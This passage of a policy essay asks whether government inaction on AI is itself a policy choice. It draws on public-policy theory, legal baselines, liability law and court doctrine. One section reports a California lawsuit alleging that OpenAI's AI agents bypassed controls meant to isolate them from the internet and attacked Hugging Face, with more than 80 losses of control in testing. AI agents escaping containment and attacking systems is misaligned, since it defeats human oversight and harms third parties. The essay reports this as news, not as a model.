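# Is government inaction on AI a policy choice? The state as regulator, funder and market participant

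## What does it mean to call government inaction a policy?

A government can write rules for a new technology or leave it to general law and the companies that make it. One argument about artificial intelligence (AI) is that leaving it alone is also a policy. On this view, a government that passes no AI law chooses to let companies decide what gets built, and is responsible for the result much as it would be for the effects of a statute. Willems (2026) states the argument in the title, *Not Regulating AI Is Still a Regulatory Choice*. An article in the business magazine Worth applies it to Washington: "We've chosen not to decide, and that choice has its own trajectory."

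Some critics deny that government has been inactive on AI. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts over 1,200 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, nearly twice the previous year's number, of which almost 150 became law. These bills are evidence against the claim that American government as a whole has been inactive, though hardly against the same claim about Congress. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, says policymakers have moved quickly to restrain the leading AI companies, and worries more about how few limits there are on the government's power to punish them. Other critics accept that governments have been inactive but deny that they chose to be. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that draws on a New York Times report, describes governments as mostly "debating, drafting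 and waiting", like a deer in the headlights, which suggests paralysis rather than a decision not to act.

Private companies build nearly all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. A government can act as a regulator of these companies, making binding rules and punishing breaches, as the European Union does with its AI Act. It can also act as a funder, paying for work it wants done, as the US National Science Foundation does with grants to university AI researchers. Or it can be a market participant, which buys, sells, lends or holds shares like any other party to a deal. The US government buys the use of AI models, and the terms of that use led to a dispute with Anthropic. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* discusses this dispute, in which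 one question was whether language models should be used in lethal autonomous weapons.

*Deciding how to respond* (2025) covers these roles in a single table of options, which lists binding law alongside seed funding, grants tied to compliance, procurement rules and state ownership. A government with no AI statute may therefore still be doing a great deal about AI, and "inaction" means little unless one specifies which tool the government has not used.

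### Dye's definition

The claim that government inaction is a policy usually takes its wording from Thomas Dye's political science textbook *Understanding Public Policy* (2013), which defines public policy as "whatever governments choose to do or not to do". Harold Lasswell and Abraham Kaplan had defined policy as a program of goals, values and practices, and Carl Friedrich had thought a goal or purpose essential. Dye replies that nobody can be sure whether a government action has a goal, or what that goal is, but anyone can observe what governments choose to do or not to do. He adds that inaction can affect society as much as action.

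The definition is very broad. *Approaches to the Study of Public Policy* objects that definitions that count every government action as policy cannot distinguish a policy from the issuing of marriage licences. Including inaction makes this problem worse, because there is no end to the things a government does not do. Congress has no law on AI-written wedding speeches, for example, but it would be odd to call that a policy.

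The word "choose" also poses a difficulty. Dye rejects goals because nobody can observe them, but when nothing has happened, nobody can observe a choice either. The vote that passes a statute is evidence that somebody wanted it, whereas the absence of a statute is equally consistent with deliberate refusal, deadlock, or nobody having considered the matter.

*Inaction and public policy* (McConnell and ’t Hart, 2019) narrows the concept by counting non-intervention as policy inaction only where the issue falls at least potentially within a government's jurisdiction and other plausible interventions were possible. To judge plausibility, it borrows the "possibility principle" from comparative politics, which rules out extreme and unprecedented options and compares inaction with those that remain. For example, a government that lets welfare payments fall behind inflation could realistically have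 raised them, so its failure to do so is inaction. It could not realistically have ended all social services overnight, so its failure to do that does not count. By the same reasoning, not requiring AI companies to report accidents is inaction, since governments impose such duties on other industries, but not banning computers isn't, because a ban would be extreme and unprecedented.

### Issues that never come up, and laws that stop fitting

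People who call inaction a decision often have in mind an idea from Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz. In 1962, they argued that political scientists had overlooked a second "face" of power by studying who won recorded decisions. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they called the use of this power "nondecision-making", which means limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues by influencing a community's values, myths and procedures. As a result, grievances never become issues that anyone must decide.

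Their example comes from a study of a small town given the pseudonym Springdale. School administrators there had real grievances, but they knew that rural values prevailed, that the town settled everything by unanimous vote and that few professionals held leading posts. They asked for nothing, so nobody ruled against them. A hypothetical AI equivalent would be ministry officials who favour licences for frontier models but never propose them, because they know their superiors think any such scheme would help China.

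Bachrach and Baratz state that a nondecision is clearly distinguishable from deciding not to act or deciding not to decide. Their idea is therefore poor support for the claim that a government chose to leave AI alone, because in a pure nondecision no government body refuses anything. They add that once a suppressed issue comes into the open, as Black Americans' demands had recently done in the South, defenders of the existing order must resist openly, and ordinary decision-making takes over. For AI, the introduction of a bill marks roughly that point.

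Inaction can also change what existing law does. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, uses the word "drift" for changes in a policy's operation or effect that occur without significant changes in its structure. Hacker's main case is a clause in ERISA, a 1974 US law on pensions and other job benefits. The clause, which almost nobody noticed at the time, exempted health plans that employers financed themselves from state regulation. This is a case of preemption, in which a higher level of government displaces the laws of a lower one. Independent insurers then ran most plans and pooled risks across many workplaces. Companies rushed to finance their own plans to escape both state rules and sharing risk with other firms. When the states later tried to extend health coverage, the clause increasingly hindered them. By then employers only had to keep Congress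 from revising it, which they did fairly easily.

Hacker warns against assuming that every gap between old rules and new conditions is deliberate, since some drift is wholly inadvertent. But Hacker attributes much of it to efforts to block updates, which can give opponents of state action what they want without passing a law. Drift is most likely where officials cannot easily adapt an existing policy to new ends and where the political system makes new laws hard to pass.

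AI creates many opportunities for drift. Suppose a law requires a doctor's signature on every prescription. If doctors come to sign whatever a model has drafted, the law no longer secures a doctor's judgment, even though its wording hasn't changed. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI governance, most respondents expected AI to outpace governments' capacity to regulate it within the next decade, and rated that prospect very undesirable. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes a related problem. Programmers speak of "technical debt" when shortcuts in old code make each new feature harder to add. "Regulatory debt" builds up when a government handles new technologies with laws it wrote for other industries and purposes. A count of government activity would miss this problem, because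 officials are busy stretching old statutes to cover new cases.

### Five ways to do nothing

McConnell and ’t Hart classify inaction by its cause. For each type, they describe what happened to the alternatives, and that description serves as a test. The AI examples in the table are invented.

| Type | Test: what became of the alternatives? | Invented AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated | Officials weighed them and decided against acting, or against acting now | A ministry drafts a rule on AI companions for children, then shelves it until a two-year study reports |
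| Ideological | Officials ruled them out on principle | A governing party rejects every licence for software because it believes the state should not approve what people publish |
| Imposed | They could not win the support of people able to block them | One chamber backs audits of frontier models and the other votes them down |
| Reluctant | Officials wanted them but lacked the money, staff or a workable instrument | A regulator wants to test models for dangerous biological knowledge and employs nobody who can do it |
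| Inadvertent | Nobody in charge saw them | A transport ministry fails to notice that haulage firms let AI agents fill in their safety records |

Calculated and ideological inaction are choices in the everyday sense. Inadvertent inaction is not a choice, and reluctant inaction is hardly one unless the government itself withheld the money. Imposed inaction is harder to classify, and it matters most in systems with many veto points, such as the American one. Where one chamber voted for audits and the other voted them down, only the second chose to go without them.

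Ideological inaction can come from any part of the political spectrum and can last a long time. McConnell and ’t Hart cite the nineteenth-century Dutch prime minister Thorbecke, a Liberal, who held that government has no role in shaping the arts. Later Dutch governments kept that view and extended it to areas such as media policy.

Real cases rarely fit neatly into one type. McConnell and ’t Hart concede that the motives are often disputed. For example, a government that drops a reform under pressure from a lobby does so reluctantly but also deliberately, because it has chosen the easiest way out. Hudson, in *‘Why don’t they do something about it?’*, applied the five types to the British government in 2021. Ministers said they were waiting for vital data on COVID-19, then often ignored what the data implied, and Hudson found it hard to tell whether their failure to act was calculated or inadvertent.

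Waiting for evidence is the hardest kind of inaction to interpret, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a government wants the evidence or is using the lack of it as an excuse. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) presents the suspicious view by quoting S. J. Green, a tobacco-industry scientist: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". The word "always" goes too far, since waiting can be sound policy. McConnell and ’t Hart see no reason to assume in advance that action is better than inaction, and they cite standard advice that policymakers let some conflicts ripen and avoid knee-jerk responses to crises.

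### Can anyone observe a decision that did not happen?

Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, thought the idea of nondecisions was useless for research. Wolfinger argued that it rested on unrealistic assumptions about political life and required data that were difficult or impossible to gather. Even the data that scholars could collect would not support sensible conclusions about who held power. Nobody, including those who proposed the idea, had done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions.

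Wolfinger also noted that the concept had broadened. In a 1970 book on Baltimore, Bachrach and Baratz redefined a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. Wolfinger remarked that, on this definition, decision-makers make a nondecision every time they win. The book counted a business association's warm support for racial integration as a nondecision, on the ground that it deepened a split between middle-class and militant Black residents. If supporting a cause can count as suppressing it, no evidence could show that a nondecision had not taken place.

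The defenders had some good answers. Bachrach and Baratz had conceded in 1963 that nobody can see a nondecision, but said a researcher can find the unvoiced grievance and the rules and habits that suppress it. When critics objected that their approach required mind-reading, they replied that courts infer intent from conduct every day. McConnell and ’t Hart cite Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of why air pollution failed to become an issue in Gary and East Chicago, Indiana, and recommend comparing governments that faced the same problem and responded differently. If one government acted, its neighbour probably could have too.

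*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticizes Bachrach and Baratz for failing to separate nondecisions that somebody brings about through covert control from those that result from a general bias in the system. Only nondecisions of the first kind can be anyone's choice.

Wolfinger's objection has most force where nobody ever raised the issue, and very little where a bill had a hearing and a vote. This suggests that a government chose inaction if it knew of the issue, had the power to act, and had an option before it that it did not take. Outsiders can apply this test. Hearings and official reports show knowledge. Constitutions and statutes show power, though a regulator also needs staff and money. A bill or draft rule shows the option, and a veto, lost vote or expired session shows that the government did not take it. Inadvertent inaction fails the test because the government did not know of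 the issue, and most reluctant inaction fails because the government lacked the power to act. The lack of a law on wedding speeches fails because nobody has proposed one.

The test does not consider motive, so it cannot distinguish calculated inaction from ideological inaction. It does require a named actor. A president who vetoes an AI bill meets all four conditions, while the majority that passed the bill but cannot override the veto does not meet the condition of power. "The government chose" is often shorthand for a choice by a committee chair or a blocking minority. A bill that dies because the session ran out is a weaker case. It still meets the test because somebody drew up the calendar and put other business first, although McConnell and ’t Hart call setting issues aside a fact of life for governments with limited attention.

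The test will undercount chosen inaction. If powerful interests keep an issue so quiet that nobody drafts a bill, then under the test the government had no option and so made no choice. Yet this power to keep issues quiet is exactly what Bachrach and Baratz wanted to expose. Still, when making a charge against a government, it is better to undercount chosen inaction than to overcount it.

### Effects, choice and responsibility

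People who call inaction a policy may mean that it has effects, that the government chose it, or that the government is responsible for what followed. Each claim needs its own evidence, but people arguing about AI tend to switch between them without saying so.

The claim about effects is the easiest to defend, and it does not depend on anyone's intentions. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that when governments rely too heavily on industry for technical standards, private actors make decisions about values that publicly accountable ones ought to make. If they are right, this happens whether a legislature refused to set standards or never considered doing so. But effects also need proof, which requires showing what would have happened had the government acted. A government that rejects a safety rule every company already follows has made a choice but changed very little.

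Responsibility does not follow from the other two. A government may choose to wait for good reasons and see harm result. It then owes the public an explanation, but it may still have been right to wait. Responsibility also doesn't always require a choice. An inspectorate that never looks for a danger it is supposed to look for is plainly at fault, even if it made no choice about that danger.

A single case sometimes supports all three claims. Hudson quotes George Osborne, a former British finance minister, on the long failure to reform care for elderly and disabled people: "It's much more straightforward politically to keep kicking the can down the road." Osborne's words are direct evidence of a choice. Hudson adds the claim about effects, saying that the failure affected the lives of people who needed care, and blames Osborne for not considering them.

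In the column *Behind the Curtain*, the Axios journalist Jim VandeHei (2026) writes that the White House, Congress and the leading AI companies "have allowed AI to grow faster, stronger, more powerful", with no serious effort to control it. The word "allowed" implies all three claims at once, about very different actors. The companies built the systems, while the White House and Congress at most let them do so. How much a government "lets" a company do depends on the legal baseline, meaning the property, contract and liability law already in force before anyone proposes a rule for AI.

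## Is a market without AI-specific rules free of government choices?

A company that makes a chatbot depends on the state even without an AI law. Courts enforce its contracts, police arrest people who steal its chips, and company law allows it to exist. According to a century-old argument in legal theory, rules like these make every market partly the government's doing. On this view, a state that "leaves the market alone" is keeping one set of rules when it could have another.

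### Property, contract and the baseline

The American lawyer and economist Robert Hale made the classic version of this argument in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923). He was answering the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted government to prevent violence and fraud, enforce contracts and mostly leave industry alone. Hale argued that when a government protects property, it doesn't interfere with the owner, but it forces everyone else not to use the property, even peacefully. The owner can lift that duty for a price, so someone who buys a bag of peanuts for five cents is paying for legal permission to eat them.

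A person with no money cannot legally eat other people's food, farm their land or use their machines, and so has to work on terms that some employer will accept. Workers can push back by withholding their labour. Hale concluded that what each side earns depends on how much damage it could do by refusing to deal, and governments can alter that by changing who owns what and on what conditions.

If Hale is right, a state acts whenever it enforces a market's rules, but it doesn't necessarily act badly. Hale insisted that calling an act coercive does not condemn it, and he thought that moving control of a factory from its owner to officials or a union would only change who imposes the constraint. Progressive legal scholars and conservatives such as Sohrab Ahmari now both use Hale to indict capitalism, as the blogger bleedingheartlibertarian notes in *Are Markets Coercive*, but Hale's 1923 argument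 doesn't go that far.

Some libertarians object to using the word "coercion" so broadly. An essay on the Mises Institute's website criticizes the economist Friedrich Hayek for applying it to nagging as well as physical violence. Hale's main point still holds under a narrower definition, because court orders ultimately rest on physical force and protect owners even from people who use none. For example, someone who copies an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, uses no violence and leaves the company's own copy intact, but a court can still order that person to stop.

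Karl Polanyi argued in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that Parliament created England's free market in labour. Many parishes had topped up low wages out of local taxes until the Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 left the able-bodied poor to choose between the workhouse and whatever wage they could get. "Laissez-faire was planned; planning was not," Polanyi wrote. Politicians of all parties later passed factory and public health laws piecemeal, in reaction to particular harms.

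The American internet is a good example of an unregulated market that began as a plan, though one country's history can't prove that every such market did. In Section 230, part of a 1996 law, Congress declared that it wanted to preserve a free market for the internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation", and it pursued that aim by protecting online services from liability for what their users post.

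Cass Sunstein's article *Lochner's Legacy* (1987) is about how judges decide what counts as interference. In Lochner v. New York (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. Sunstein argues, as Bernstein (2003) summarizes him in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, that the Justices mistook market ordering under the common law (the judge-made law of property, contract and injury) for a part of nature and used it as the baseline for judging new laws. In 1937 the Court upheld a minimum wage for women and described the lack of one as, in effect, "a subsidy for unconscionable employers". The Court had changed its baseline, and now treated low wages as a government favour rather than a natural state of affairs.

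Bernstein criticizes this history, and the record is mixed. In 1917, for example, the Court upheld compulsory workers' compensation, which replaced the common law on workplace injuries. But the point about baselines doesn't depend on what judges believed in 1905. Anyone who calls a measure an intervention must say what it departs from. If no baseline is neutral, critics of existing law must also defend the baseline they prefer on its merits.

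### Who pays for a chatbot's mistake?

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller he can safely take, follows the answer and ends up with a $100,000 hospital bill. Even if there is no AI statute, older law determines who bears the cost.

Under ordinary negligence law, the patient must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. A defamation case in Georgia suggests how hard that could be. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to an embezzlement scheme. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, leaving Walters to bear any damage to his reputation. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court reasoned that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person would take its output as fact, and that OpenAI had made extensive efforts to reduce errors.

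A Munich court treated a similar error more strictly. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely tied two publishers to scams. According to an article on Techdirt's *liability* page, the court classed the summaries as Google's own content and issued a temporary injunction against the false claims. The cases differ, since an order to stop is easier to win than damages, but the court held Google directly responsible for what its model had written.

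Product liability law might help the patient more, because a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product even if nobody proves it was careless. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a family sued a chatbot's maker after a teenager's suicide. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* explains that the court treated the chatbot as a product and let the product liability claims go forward. The ruling came early in the case and did not decide whether the design was defective. Another court might treat a chatbot's answer like the contents of a book. In 1991, a federal appeals court held that a publisher was not liable to two people who needed liver transplants after relying on its mushroom encyclopedia.

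Section 230 could end the patient's case regardless of the rule on fault. It protects a service from liability only for information that someone else provided. Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that many courts ask whether the service "materially contributed" to what made the content unlawful. In a housing discrimination case, Roommates.com had immunity for an open text box in which users described the roommate they wanted, but not for a search system that filtered listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children.

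A chatbot that repeats a passage from a medical website is closer to the text box, while one that makes up a dose is closer to the filter, or beyond it. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, thinks the company behind a chatbot would not have immunity, according to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026). The contrary view is that a model only recombines other people's text in response to a user's prompt. District court rulings on related questions are mixed. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* cites one that let a platform keep its immunity when it used AI to moderate posts, and others suggesting that a platform might lose immunity by using AI to enhance advertisements.

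AI companies have had little wish to settle whether Section 230 protects them. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*, writes that as of April 2026 nobody had materially raised Section 230 in a case about AI-generated text. According to Tran, AI companies would like courts to treat their models' output as speech protected by the First Amendment, and the companies themselves as mere hosts covered by Section 230. They could lose both protections at once by testing this in court, and OpenAI won the Walters case without doing so.

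Even the timing of an appeal affects who pays. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Meta could not immediately appeal a ruling denying it Section 230 immunity. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) objects that this removes the most useful part of the law. A company that would eventually win must first pay for a long lawsuit, as Cope (2026) also complains in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*. In Hale's terms, the ruling gives plaintiffs more bargaining power in settlement talks.

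If the patient wins, company law determines whose money can be used to pay the damages. Shareholders normally lose no more than they invested, so if the company goes bankrupt, the patient bears any loss it cannot cover. In a suit filed in June 2026, the Florida Attorney General asks a court to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for harm to Floridians.

Authors own the copyright in the books used to train the chatbot, but it is less clear whether this lets them refuse to have a model trained on their work. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. On Alsup's reasoning, a company that bought one copy of each book would owe the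 authors nothing more for the training. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets copyright holders opt out of commercial text and data mining.

The table changes one rule at a time and leaves the rest of the law as it is.

| Rule | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | The patient must prove carelessness and, if he can't, pays the bill | The chatbot counts as a product, and the company pays if a defect caused the injury |
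| Section 230 | The answer counts as other people's information, and the patient pays | The answer counts as the company's own, and the claim can proceed |
| Company law | The company is bankrupt, its owners owe nothing more, and the patient bears the shortfall | A court can reach the owners' or executives' own money |
| Copyright | Training is fair use, and authors receive nothing for it | Training needs a licence, and the company pays authors |

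The White House proposed another change in March 2026. Its framework for AI legislation recommends that states not hold developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use" of their models. This would not affect the patient's case, because the patient broke no law. But if a swindler used the same chatbot to empty a widow's bank account, her state could no longer make the developer share the loss, even if the chatbot lacked an obvious safeguard. The exception would be if a court treated the missing safeguard as the developer's own design failure. Tran expects that uncertainty over the line between third-party misuse and design failure would push state legislatures towards narrow requirements.

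An outcome can depend heavily on law without anyone having chosen it. When Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, it made no decision about chatbots. By December 2023, however, the Congressional Research Service had told members that it was unclear whether the law's immunity covered generative AI, and Senator Josh Hawley had asked the Senate to pass, by unanimous consent, a bill saying it did not. Senator Ted Cruz blocked the request by objecting. From then on, Congress knew about the ambiguity it was leaving in place.

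### Does existing law already regulate AI?

Some defenders of non-regulation say the law already covers AI, because fraud, negligence and consumer protection law apply to it as to everything else. Strong evidence for this came on November 16, 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint describes an attack by about 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with limited human direction) that lasted roughly two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and was testing them in a flawed environment without proper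 oversight. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and says it is tightening those controls and adding monitoring.

The suit rests on two general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance provisions, which date from 1872, cover interference with rights shared by a community. California also has an AI statute, SB 53, which requires safety disclosures from frontier developers, but Bonta could have sued on both grounds without it. Other plaintiffs have used similar laws. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and nuisance among Florida's claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes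 eight more state suits from October, which mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. In November, nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

These cases are evidence against the claim that AI is simply unregulated in the United States, but they also show where general law is weak. It mostly works after the damage is done, and it depends on somebody finding out. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of its own agents' attack from Hugging Face, days later, and has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times in testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta's office also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and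 redacted letters. A duty to report incidents would have produced some of this information without a lawsuit.

The penalties are also hard to predict. California is seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants for every proven violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted a violation for every customer who read a misleading statement about safety, the total could be enormous. California is also asking for a court order that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices, which may matter more than the penalties.

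Other general laws are awkward to apply to AI agents. The Ninth Circuit ruled in August 2026 that under the federal hacking statute a person, rather than an AI agent, does the "accessing". According to an article on Techdirt's *negligence* page, the hard part is working out which person that is.

Existing law therefore does regulate AI, though unevenly and often late, so it is wrong to say that companies operate in a legal vacuum. But relying on existing law is still a choice. A legislature that knows about the problem and leaves it to an old nuisance law lets judges set the standard case by case, after something has gone wrong. That may be a good method, and many legislators prefer it.

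### General rules and directed industries

Hayek offers classical liberals a better reply, because he accepts that markets rest on law. "In no system that could be rationally defended would the state just do nothing," he wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). He cared about the kind of rule the state made. People who write general rules cannot know whom those rules will help, whereas people who direct an industry must decide whose needs come first. A highway code, for example, tells drivers how to behave on whatever journey they choose, but does not order them to a particular town.

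On this view, a state that applies negligence law to chatbots has chosen very little about chatbots. Companies can build tutors, companions or coding tools, provided they pay for the harm they carelessly cause. A ministry that ordered them to build medical chatbots instead of companions would be doing something quite different. Hale granted part of this. One can oppose government direction of industry, Hale wrote, without thinking that market demand directs it perfectly, provided one believes that government would probably do worse. (Whether companies choose well is a separate question.)

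The distinction is sound, but it doesn't always favour leaving AI alone. A shield for AI developers against liability for their users' crimes excuses one industry from a risk that others may face, so it looks more like a favour than a general rule. Section 230 also singles out a type of business. But a rule that every operator of dangerous equipment must report serious accidents would pass Hayek's test even if it covered AI labs.

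Lawmakers can also learn over time who benefits from a general rule. The judges who developed negligence law didn't know whether it would help or hurt OpenAI, but a legislature reviewing that law today knows which companies would gain from keeping it. Keeping an old general rule is still different from writing a new one for a favoured firm, but legislators can no longer claim ignorance of whom it helps. Hayek's argument shows that a government can choose the rules without choosing the products, which is a good reason not to describe non-regulation as secret central planning.

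### Are governments as responsible for omissions as for acts?

Most people think it is worse to push someone into a river than to fail to pull them out. Hale noticed that the law sometimes holds people liable for failing to act. A driver does nothing wrong by starting a car, but can be liable for failing to stop it before it hits someone. If the state has created a market through property and company law, perhaps it is more like the driver than a bystander at the river.

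Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule went further in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005). They argued that the distinction between acts and omissions makes little sense for governments, which are always choosing among possible policies and affecting who lives and who dies. In their example, if each execution deters several murders, as some economists had estimated, a government that refuses to execute murderers is choosing a policy under which more innocent people die.

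John Donohue and Justin Wolfers showed that the deterrence estimates changed drastically with small changes in method. Carol Steiker disputed the moral argument, replying that intention matters for governments as it does for people. Even if a government cannot excuse itself by saying that it merely failed to act, she argued, it kills on purpose when it executes a prisoner and does not intend the murders it fails to deter.

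Steiker's reply seems right, but it allows for a lesser kind of responsibility. A government that lets a company release an unsafe chatbot doesn't intend a patient's overdose, but it may still have been wrong to do nothing about a danger it knew of. Sunstein and Vermeule's view doesn't automatically support regulation. If governments are responsible for everything they could have prevented, they are also responsible for the patients who die because a licensing rule delayed a useful medical model. On this view, the case for regulation depends on evidence about its effects.

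### What courts say about inaction

American constitutional law keeps the distinction that Sunstein and Vermeule reject. In DeShaney v. Winnebago County (1989), social workers in Wisconsin had received repeated reports that a father was abusing his young son, Joshua. They recorded signs of abuse but left Joshua with his father, who beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court ruled against Joshua, holding that the Constitution's guarantee of due process limits what a state may do to people but generally gives them no right to protection from private violence unless the state has restricted their freedom, as it does with prisoners.

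Justice Brennan dissented, arguing that Wisconsin had acted by directing everyone who suspected abuse to one department, so neighbours and doctors who reported their fears would think they had done their part. His reasoning bears on federal preemption of AI law. If Congress barred the states from regulating AI developers and passed no rules of its own, it would likewise have cut off other sources of help. That is harder to call an omission than simply doing nothing, though under the DeShaney majority's rule an injured person would still have no constitutional claim.

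Heckler v. Chaney (1985) applied a similar idea to agencies. Prisoners awaiting lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs it had never approved for executions. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce the law, partly because agencies have limited staff and must set priorities. The Court added that an agency that declines to act generally does not exercise coercive power over anyone's liberty or property. Hale would have disputed that, since the agency's refusal affected what other people could lawfully do to the prisoners. The argument about limited staff is stronger because it holds whatever baseline one adopts.

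In Massachusetts v. EPA (2007), the Supreme Court rejected an agency's refusal to regulate. Private organizations had asked the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and it declined, partly because it considered regulation unwise at the time. The Court held, five to four, that the Clean Air Act covered these gases and that the agency could refuse only for reasons grounded in the statute, but it did not order the agency to regulate. Unlike the prisoners in Heckler, the petitioners wanted a new rule, and the law required the agency to give public reasons for refusing one.

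A statute that told the agency to regulate pollutants it judged dangerous was decisive. Without a comparable AI statute, a petitioner has much less legal basis for challenging an agency's inaction, and no American court can order Congress to pass one. Congress's inaction on AI therefore also shields agencies from having to justify their own inaction.

The European Court of Human Rights takes a different approach. In Osman v. United Kingdom (1998), a teacher obsessed with a pupil had shot the boy and killed his father after the school repeatedly raised concerns with the police. The court held that a state violates the right to life if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life and failed to take reasonable steps within their powers. It found no violation because the police had lacked sufficient warning. The court's test resembles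 the one for chosen inaction, which requires knowledge, power and an available option. But "ought to have known" also covers some inadvertent inaction, so the court can hold a state responsible for inaction it never chose.

An AI case would rarely fit Osman, because the people at risk are usually unknown in advance. KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland (2024) goes beyond identified victims. An association of older Swiss women complained that their government was doing too little about climate change. The court found that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life, chiefly because its legal framework had critical gaps, including no quantified limit on national emissions. It left Switzerland considerable freedom over how to cut emissions, and it rejected the claims of four individual women because they had not shown that they were affected intensely enough.

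Campaigners could try to extend this reasoning to AI, but the court relied on a broad scientific consensus about climate change and on targets that states had already accepted. AI has no agreed measure comparable to tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI contains principles and procedures but no numerical limits.

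## Which decisions not to regulate AI have governments made?

American officials have often written that they intend to leave a new technology alone, so the United States is the easiest country in which to test whether governments choose inaction. Some American measures also look like restraint but are attempts to stop others from making rules.

### Restraint in writing, 1997 to 2025

In July 1997 the Clinton administration published a policy paper, the Framework for Global Electronic Commerce. Its first two principles were that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid undue restrictions on online trade. The administration still wanted contract, copyright and fraud law to work online, and it made exceptions to its principles, such as a law Clinton signed in 1998 to protect children's privacy on websites. Defenders of light AI rules still hold the paper up as a model,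 though it concerned online commerce rather than AI.

In November 2020, the White House budget office told agencies to consider a new AI rule only after concluding that federal regulation was necessary. If an agency found that a rule's benefits would not justify its costs, it could consider "not taking any action". Governments seldom authorize inaction so plainly. Officials meant this inaction to be calculated, since an agency had to examine the matter first.

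Most agencies may never have decided whether to regulate AI. Guidance from the White House budget office gave them until May 2021 to publish plans describing their authority over AI. In 2022, three Stanford researchers, Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho, found that nearly nine in ten of the agencies they checked had not published one. So although the guidance is good evidence that the White House chose restraint, it is weak evidence that any particular agency did.

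By contrast, President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies, among other things, to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold only the largest training runs reach, and to share their safety test results. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. He later called it an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

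The revocation easily meets the test for chosen inaction, because Trump knew of the issue, had the power to keep the order, and signed the document ending it. Biden's Commerce Department bears some responsibility for how easy this was. In September 2024 it proposed a regulation to make the reporting duty permanent but never finished it, and a finished regulation would have taken Trump far longer to repeal.

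### The Senate refuses to stop the states

Without a federal statute, states can make their own AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of these laws for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

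Senators disliked the ban less than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass it, voted to remove it after a compromise with his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn fell apart the night before. The senators declined to stop others from regulating AI but did not vote to regulate it themselves. In this case, congressional inaction left more AI rules in force than passing the ban would have.

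Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, saw a broad new coalition behind the result but also saw its limits: "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want." Supporters of the ban tried again later in 2025 through the annual defence bill and failed, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026).

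### What the state laws require

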